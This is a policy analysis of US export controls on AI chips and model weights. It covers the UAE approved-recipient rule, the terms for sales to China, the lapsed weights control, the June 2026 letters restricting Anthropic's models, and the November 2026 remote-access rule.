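| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

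The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. The armed forces, however, can receive AI chips directly and indefinitely. American controls keep such chips from China partly to prevent their military use, so here BIS relies on its judgement of the user rather than on any limit on use.

This list affects access to AI chips far more than A:5 status does. American regulations contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, but BIS currently enforces it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with parents in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have lifted the requirement for Emirati buyers, so BIS added a clause to prevent that. An unlisted company in Dubai still needs a licence for a chip that French, Indian or Malaysian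 companies with no parent in those places can buy without one. The UAE has worse terms on chips than the rest of A:5 and many countries outside it.

Intermediaries need not be on the list. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues advise exporters to check the purchaser, the final recipient and all end users. A customer who only rents computing time over a network is a harder case because the chips never move. BIS addressed remote access in a separate rule in November 2026.

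#### The April 2027 deadline

The deadline for G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 falls 270 days after the rule took effect. In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that the two will have to apply for authorisation to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. But under the binding part, the approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice, and the text does not mention becoming a U.S. company. On a literal reading, G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing.

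Neither part defines "US company". *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export lawyers had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. G42 might have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake to American investors, or put sensitive operations under a separate American board. Hindustan Times reported in July that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for G42 to be mostly American-owned. By November, G42 was saying only that it already had substantial American ties and was keeping its options under review.

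American ownership would hurt G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI", meaning computing that a customer government can use under its own jurisdiction. But American police with a warrant can demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch. The UAE also has some influence over the outcome because it is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

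The deadline comes closer than anything else in the rule to making supply depend on conduct. If BIS does nothing, the approval ends on a fixed date, whereas someone would have to decide to withdraw an open-ended approval and defend that decision. But the published test concerns ownership, so a company could pass or fail it regardless of its record on diversion.

#### How names join the list

Companies that want to join ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS tells the applicant within five more days and, if the Secretary approves, starts the process of adding the company's name. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary export licences, have no stated role. BIS will weigh each applicant's compliance capabilities and track record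 but has set no minimum for either.

The regulation will list successful applicants, but the rule does not require BIS to publish refusals. Outsiders will therefore not learn whether anyone was refused, and they would need to see the refusals to judge whether BIS applies a standard.

BIS does not list MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, but says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company for chips and servers. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement appears only in the explanatory text, so each MGX transaction still needs a licence. Even so, BIS has publicly promised goodwill towards one named firm without attaching any condition.

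#### The controls that remain, and the ones that are missing

Listed recipients are still subject to the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the regulations. For example, G42 could not lawfully pass a server to a firm on the Entity List. American law also covers exporters who ignore warning signs, because it treats awareness of a high probability of a violation as knowledge. These constraints are legally binding, but they applied before the deal and apply almost everywhere else, so the UAE gave nothing new by accepting them.

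The rule sets no volume cap, gives American officials no right to inspect the chips, and doesn't require recipients to report where the chips are or who uses them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but the rule doesn't oblige a listed company to let that officer into a data centre. STA's certification, notification and record-keeping conditions don't apply to chips for listed recipients, because those chips need no authorisation at all.

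BIS also loses information. It expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, and it will no longer see the purchase orders that came with the applications for AI chips. Conditions in existing licences should continue to govern the chips shipped under them, but new shipments to Microsoft or G42 have no licence, so BIS cannot attach licence conditions to them.

Defenders can fairly reply that the safeguards are elsewhere, in the 2025 framework, the Microsoft contract and G42's tracking system. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to shape what Washington asks of others. That may happen in practice, but a former condition of supply would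 then be only an expectation, which a company could fail to meet without breaking the law.

### The company the UAE keeps in group A:5

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts favoured countries into six columns. A:1 lists members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, A:2 the Missile Technology Control Regime, A:3 the Australia Group and A:4 the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These columns omit some members, including Russia, but a mark in any of them reflects a commitment to a group of states. A:5 and A:6 show only how the United States has chosen to treat a country.

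Until July 2026, every country in A:5 belonged to at least three of the four regimes. Of the 37 countries then in the group, 29 belonged to all four. Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia lacked only the missile regime, and India lacked only the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The UAE's row has a single mark, under A:5. Other places that apply similar controls from outside the regimes, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, are in A:6, which gives a narrower version of STA. Taiwan therefore ranks below the UAE in this table, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips. The difference is smaller in practice, because any Taiwanese company can use the narrower version, while an unlisted Emirati company cannot use STA at all.

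India is the closest comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) said it moved India up from A:6 because India was a Major Defense Partner of the United States and had joined three of the four regimes. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, when India was the only other one. Hindustan Times reports that after the Iran war began, Emirati officials lobbying the White House cited India's upgrade as a reason to upgrade the UAE.

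The newspaper's account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, it is direct evidence that a buyer used an earlier exception as a benchmark and that the supplier gave way. The UAE got into the same group as India after meeting one of the two conditions that BIS had cited for India, and its upgrade, unlike India's, did not reward membership of the regimes. The approved list limits the damage by making the UAE's upgrade worth less than India's.

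### The stricter rule for sales to China

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licence applications to sell some AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips, which G42 and HUMAIN may buy, do not.

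An exporter must meet many conditions before BIS will consider an application on these terms. The exports must not cause delays for American customers, and production for China must not take factory capacity from chips for the United States. Military and military-intelligence users must not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer has to describe its physical security and customer checks, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

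The volume limit applies to each product separately. A company's exports of a chip to China, measured in total TPP, may not exceed 50 percent of the TPP it has shipped to American customers in that chip since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, at a TPP of about 15,800 each, the total would be 6.32 billion, and it could export up to 3.16 billion, or 200,000 chips, to China. A chip that has sold well in America for years has a large allowance from the start. The formula keeps China's supply of each chip below America's, but it doesn't fix the total computing power China can buy, because each allowance grows with American sales and there is no combined limit across products.

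An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to check that the chips perform as the exporter has described. Exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. The laboratory does not check the customer, and the rule creates no inspections inside China. BIS may confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it may be able to do little in a Chinese data centre.

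The rule lets companies apply for a licence, but a sale still needs approval and a willing buyer. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. According to Combs, by February 2026 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was arguing that Commerce should not approve sales to companies with ties to Chinese security services. Particular buyers therefore seem to have been under discussion. It remains unclear how many H200s, if any, reached China under the rule.

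The published terms for China, America's main rival, are stricter than those for the UAE, its partner. The China rule has a volume limit, product testing, a list of remote users and a restriction on trained models, and the UAE rule has none of these. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a supplier needs fewer conditions for a customer it trusts, and BIS can refuse any sale to a Chinese buyer. But the China rule shows that BIS can write such conditions into a public regulation when it wants to, so it chose to leave them out of the UAE rule.

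That choice matters for the next buyer because Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template as Washington considers other Gulf states. A government that copies the published text will get an approved list and the ordinary end-use controls, but not the security conditions of the 2025 licences or the customer checks in the Microsoft contract. The UAE Embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard", but the phrase referred to a published and legally binding promise when it was used for the Emirati nuclear agreement of 2009.

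The table applies the five questions drawn from nuclear cooperation agreements to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Published? | Binding? | Does a third party inspect? | Does continued supply depend on it? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | Subjects only | Yes, between the two companies | No inspector named | Less since July 2026, when both companies stopped needing chip licences | Partly. Microsoft controls access to its own data centres. |
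| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Summaries only, with no quantities | Unclear | No. The two governments monitor it through a working group. | Politically, with no published trigger | New supply can stop. No published term covers the return of chips. |
| Approvals for G42 and HUMAIN, November 2025 | Quantities yes, security conditions no | Yes, as conditions of export approval | No. BIS monitors compliance. | Yes for HUMAIN. G42 no longer needs a licence. | BIS can revoke approval for chips not yet shipped. |
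| UAE rule, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, as US law, but it contains almost no new Emirati pledges | No | For G42 and Core42, through the April 2027 deadline. Other approvals have no end date. | BIS can change the list by a new rule. Delivered chips stay. |
| China rule, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, through the exporter's certifications | Only before export, when a laboratory tests performance | Yes, licence by licence | BIS can refuse new licences. Delivered chips stay. |

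## Attaching conditions to model weights and model access

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be stolen by copying the file, which leaves the original in place. An inspector can find missing chips by counting them against a delivery note, but checking that the original weights are still there does not show whether other copies exist. A supplier cannot recall copies it does not know about. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on any adequate hardware, whether or not it is American.

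Hardware limits what a holder of model weights can do, because serving a large model to many users takes many chips. A partner that has bought American chips in bulk already has that hardware, so a government that approved those sales has more reason to care who gets the weights.

### Handing over, hosting and answering queries

A partner that receives the model weights can train the model further and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. The partner can also remove the developer's safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons, more easily than a user who only types questions. The supplier cannot switch off the partner's copy, so the supplier relies on the partner's pledges about where the copy stays, who uses it and whether anyone passes it on.

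Hosting means that the developer or a cloud company it trusts runs the model on machines in the partner's territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that American developers may need to do this to serve foreign customers well. Here the supplier mainly needs protection against theft by staff or outsiders, and a promise from the host government not to seize the machines.

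With remote access, the partner sends queries to the model and receives answers over a network. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The supplier can cut off access within hours, so the buyer bears more of the risk. The supplier needs to know who is using the model and why. It also has to watch for distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers to a vast number of queries. This can reproduce part of what the weights would have provided.

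### The weights control that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the US control list under the number ECCN 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. In the rule's worked example, each piece of training data costs about two operations per weight to produce an answer and four more to correct the weights, so

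operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pieces of data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the threshold. With half as many weights it would fall below. BIS used this count as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures.

The control exempted models of any size if their weights were published. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that the benefits of open models, for example to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed their risks for now. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer models whenever a developer in any country published the weights of a stronger one.

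BIS also tried to cover distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single closed model, that closed model's own training operations counted towards the new model's total.

Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could hold controlled weights without a licence at sites that met specified security standards, though not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Other companies, including Emirati ones, faced a presumption of denial. An Emirati customer could still have queried the same models, because the rule added no restriction on access over a network.

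On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still formally in force a year later because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, although some later accounts treat the control as having ended with the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the rule that restricted remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

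For eighteen months, the United States had a control on model weights that its enforcement staff had instructions to ignore. An ally that copied the text to match American policy would have been stricter than the United States. Since November, no entry on the US list has named model weights, although the general controls on dangerous uses and barred users remain.

### The June 2026 letters

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

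This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to specific parties in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Users in Britain needed a licence just as users in China did, regardless of their country's standing in the US export rules.

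The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon reported one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to officials, who feared that attackers could use it for cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, saying it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts and criticises the letter for setting no standard. He also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Outsiders therefore had reason to wonder whether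 the government issued the order because of the danger or because the company was Anthropic.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement on Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released a new model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. This weakens the suspicion that Washington was interested only in Anthropic.

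Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The June list and the one BIS wrote for the UAE in July both name the recipients who may have the technology. But the June list contained American institutions, so it did not help allied governments or companies. Foreign customers of Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days.

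The episode gave foreign governments a reason to seek guarantees, such as notice before a cut-off or a promise of continued service. Hosting a copy in their own countries would give them only limited protection, because an American developer would still have to obey a US order to switch it off. Only possession of the weights fully protects a buyer from such an order, but a supplier can't take weights back once it has handed them over. A government that can't get closed weights on acceptable terms can also turn to open models, which the US government cannot withdraw.

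### Is a query an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export.

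BIS had long taken the opposite view, telling companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to regulate remote use, which suggests that the House thought BIS lacked it.

For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute is over the meaning of "release". Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the weights, design or source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

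Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include an answer containing a working cyber weapon. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify a ban on all queries only if the model's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. The letter also named the models without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

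The argument that ordinary queries to a model are not exports looks stronger, at least until Congress changes the law. That argument does not cover the weights, which Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat as technology. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights is therefore in a different legal position from a foreign customer who sends it queries.

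Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but conceded nothing. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that a licence was "no longer required" for the models' export or deemed export, which implies that one had been required before.

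The November 2026 rule restricts remote use without relying on this theory. It requires a licence for the chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies substantial computing power. A bilateral deal could likewise make limits on queries a condition of supplying the chips, over which American legal authority is much better established.

### What a deal on weights would need to say

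No government-to-government agreement on the transfer of model weights appears to be public. The published summaries of the US–UAE framework include no terms for weights. The Microsoft–G42 contract comes closer because it covers technology transfer, but it is a private agreement. The June 26 letter granted access to a named model, but the recipients were American institutions and no weights were transferred.

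The defunct January 2025 rule is the most detailed model for a deal. Its legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), included conditions for giving data centres advance approval to receive chips. A company from outside the group of close partners could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the US government. Even then, a data centre outside the partner countries could hold controlled weights only if a company from a partner country owned or operated it. The planned Abu Dhabi campus, with its American operators, could have met that condition.

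| Term | What the January 2025 rule required | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | The US standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. Weights on machines that no other organisation uses. | Largely. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to the security standard every year. |
| Location and operator | A site in a close partner country, or one that a company from such a country owns or operates | Yes for declared copies, no for hidden ones |
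| Who may query | Logs of use, but no ban on foreign queries | Partly. Logs identify accounts, which may hide the real user. |
| Staff | No unescorted access for people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence service of China or another embargoed country | Partly. A checker depends on employment records that such a person may have falsified. |
| Audit | Records kept for five years, and cooperation with BIS audits of records and sites | Yes. A refusal is itself visible. |
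| Deletion | Nothing on weights, only on the disposal of chips | Only for copies the inspector knows about |

Under one unusual security condition, the operator had to set a maximum output rate for every connection through which someone could reach the weights. If a thief could extract all the weights at that rate within six months, the operator had to restrict the connection to a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering queries, and secure it against extraction. For the one-terabyte model above, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, or about 16,000 word fragments a second at roughly four bytes each, which a popular service would easily exceed. An inspector can measure the output rate from outside the model, so this condition is one of the easier ones to verify, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

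Limits on who may query a model depend on the company that runs the service. Reddie argues that controls on use turn AI developers into gatekeepers, who must judge their customers' intentions despite a commercial interest in serving them. Anthropic's shutdown shows that a limit based on nationality works only if the company has already built identity checks. A narrower approach would follow the Bureau of Industry and Security, which requires a list of remote users for chip sales to China. A deal on model access could require the same kind of list and let an inspector compare it with the service's logs.

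A promise to delete weights is the hardest to verify, because an inspector can watch an operator erase a known copy but can't prove that no other copy exists. A supplier that runs the machines and holds the keys to encrypted weights can make the stored file useless by withholding the keys, but this doesn't help if someone copied the weights while the model was running. A supplier that may want to end the arrangement is therefore safer hosting the model itself or answering queries than handing over the weights and relying on a promise to delete them. The promise matters less for an older model, since the weights lose most of their strategic value once anyone can download an equally capable open model.

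## Choosing between one rule for all and separate deals

A supplier with many potential buyers can publish one rule that sorts every country into tiers. It can also offer better access under that rule to governments that make stated commitments. Alternatively, it can negotiate with each buyer separately, as the United States did with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, or form a club of partners. The United States has tried versions of all four since January 2025. The choice matters for shared controls because it determines whether other countries can see the terms of access and have any say in them.

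### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also created the short-lived control on model weights, combined published tiers with negotiated upgrades.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Companies based there could get AI chips without a licence if they certified that they would not resell the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The strict existing rules stayed in place for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries were in the middle tier.

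The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the Diffusion Rule's top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and its companies had to be in a position to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. A country could not easily tell whether it met either criterion. Poland belongs to all four multilateral regimes but was in the middle tier with 16 other EU members, while Taiwan belongs to none and was in the top tier. Access to the rule's best terms therefore depended little on regime membership, as was later true of the UAE deal. If membership now brings a smaller reward, bilateral deals are only part of the reason.

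Each middle-tier country could receive chips totalling up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. The cap was the same for every country in the tier, so India had the same allowance as Malta. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse after that, and it promised to publish running totals. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each recipient, did not count towards the cap, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025).

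A government could get a higher cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS could then raise the cap by up to 100 percent and would name the country in the regulation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimates the doubled cap at roughly 100,000 high-end chips. An exporter that wanted to exceed the cap could list in its application the foreign officials whom the US government should approach.

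Larger quantities went to approved data centres, whose owners had to pass a security review by several agencies. A company based in a top-tier country could get a single approval for sites almost anywhere. In return, it could keep at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top-tier countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE.

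A company from the middle tier needed a separate approval for each country. Each approval let it install up to about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Chips installed under these approvals did not count towards the country's cap.

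### The UAE's chips against the cap

Reuters reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Even if every chip were only an H100, that would be ten times the cap. The cap covered three years, and over that period the UAE could have imported 1.5 million chips, or thirty times the cap. A GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100, so 500,000 of them would come to almost 40 times the cap in a single year.

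These ratios exaggerate the difference between the two designs, because the cap did not apply to approved data centres. Steptoe wrote in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would have barred G42 and HUMAIN from the large orders then expected. That is probably right for orders of hundreds of thousands of chips. But G42's November 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 130,000 H100s by TPP. By the second quarter of 2026, around when the first batch arrived, the Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company install about 170,000 H100s in one country.

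Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 would have had to pass the security review first, and the UAE would have needed an arrangement with Washington. So the early approvals differed from the rule more in openness than in quantity. Any government could have read the rule's security standard and limit, but the conditions on G42's chips are unpublished. The difference in quantity grew in July 2026, when BIS let G42 buy chips without a licence or a volume limit.

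### Why the Diffusion Rule fell, and what the gap cost

Allies objected to their place in the tiers, and Steptoe lists Poland and Israel among them. American industry opposed the whole scheme. SIA (2025), the US chipmakers' trade association, complained that BIS had sent the rule for publication without formally consulting industry and had calibrated it poorly. It also called "simply incorrect" BIS's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected.

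Critics also argued that the caps would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers. This risk was small in 2025, when, according to Steptoe, China's best chip was four years behind America's and China had about a tenth as much total computing power. The argument was stronger for the later years of the schedule.

Steptoe illustrates how tight the limits were by comparing the 0.2 gigawatts that one middle-tier company's 2027 allowance would use with a forecast of 68 gigawatts of extra demand from AI data centres. But the forecast is for the whole world, while the allowance is for one company in one country, so the comparison makes the limits look much tighter than they were.

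Industry and foreign partners were protesting the rule when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The administration promised "much simpler" guidance, which arrived eighteen months later.

In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older controls still applied. For example, BIS did not confirm the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad until 31 May 2026, in guidance that the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites an industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported through this gap, but one unnamed source is weak evidence for so large a number. Any such leakage came from the lack of a common rule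 and would have happened without the Gulf deals. Anyone measuring leakage since the UAE framework, which dates from the same month, has to separate it from leakage caused by the deals.

BIS drafted a successor, which leaked in March 2026. It sorted purchases by size and also applied to allies. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which draws on press reports, orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have had the easiest route, while larger ones would probably have needed prior approval. For a single buyer to get more than 200,000, its government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to make matching investments in American AI.

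The top level of that draft turned the terms of the Emirati deal into a general rule, copying its investment pledge as well as its security assurances. This is the clearest sign so far that officials saw the deal as a template. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, agreed that the draft could limit the spread of the technology. But he worried that the administration wanted a worldwide licence requirement more for leverage over allies than for security. The government withdrew the draft about a week after the first press report, before his concern could be tested.

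### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the caps and the programme for approved data centres. It replaces them with one worldwide control on how data centres use chips, and licence requirements for particular countries.

The worldwide control covers remote access to AI chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites that pool their computing power count as one data centre. Systems that only recommend products or content,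 such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The control also covers indirect customers, such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A data centre that starts serving such customers after delivery also needs a licence, and those already serving them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

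The threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the old control on model weights began to apply. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. Those chips would not be much help in training one very large model, though they would be enough to serve a smaller one to many users.

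The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The four Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them there.

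Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports each month who received which chips, how many and where. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS will decide applications case by case. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement.

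The Secretary of Commerce can add countries without any other government's agreement, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Before BIS released the rule, The Information reported a list that included Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026). Neither country is on the final list. If the earlier report was accurate, the published standard does not explain why they were removed.

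### A common floor under separate terms

Since November 2026, the same limit on serving Chinese customers has applied to American chips in Abu Dhabi, Frankfurt and Kuala Lumpur. Each destination also has its own terms for buying the chips.

| Recipient | Does the exporter need a licence for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| A company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or its subsidiary anywhere | Yes. BIS normally refuses, with a case-by-case route for some chips to China. |
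| A company in Britain, Germany or Japan, with ordinary customers | No |
| A company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports |
| A company in the UAE | No if it is on BIS's approved list, otherwise yes |
| A company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies from embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP | Yes, whoever owns it |

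For the UAE, the worldwide control partly fills a gap in the July rule, which did not cover remote users. Holland & Knight notes that approved recipients keep their exception from the UAE's own licence requirement. That exception does not extend to the worldwide control, so G42's suppliers now have to ask who rents its computing power, even though they need no licence to sell to G42 for ordinary use.

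The November rule also gives BIS published grounds for withdrawing favourable treatment. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences or lowering a country's status in US export rules. The UAE has more to lose than most countries from a lower status, since it has only just risen to A:5. But BIS has committed only to considering these steps.

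The separate deals still set how many chips a trusted buyer may have and whether inspectors can enter data centres, or leave these matters open, because the common minimum standard covers neither.

### The exports programme and Pax Silica

Two other American initiatives deal with many countries at once, but neither contains shared export rules.

The American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order of July 2025, is meant to promote sales. On 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications to sell abroad, with a 90-day window for proposals starting on 1 April. A group can be a "pre-set" consortium, which covers every layer and keeps a standing offer, or an "on-demand" one, which forms for a single opportunity and supplies only what that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce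 selects the consortia in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Energy, among others.

The programme decides which companies sell with government backing. According to Fudan University, it has no common list of promises for buyer governments to make. If every package came with the same customer checks, the programme could still spread common practices by contract, as Microsoft's agreement with G42 did on a smaller scale.

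Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, is closer to a club. It covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed it in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on widening access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

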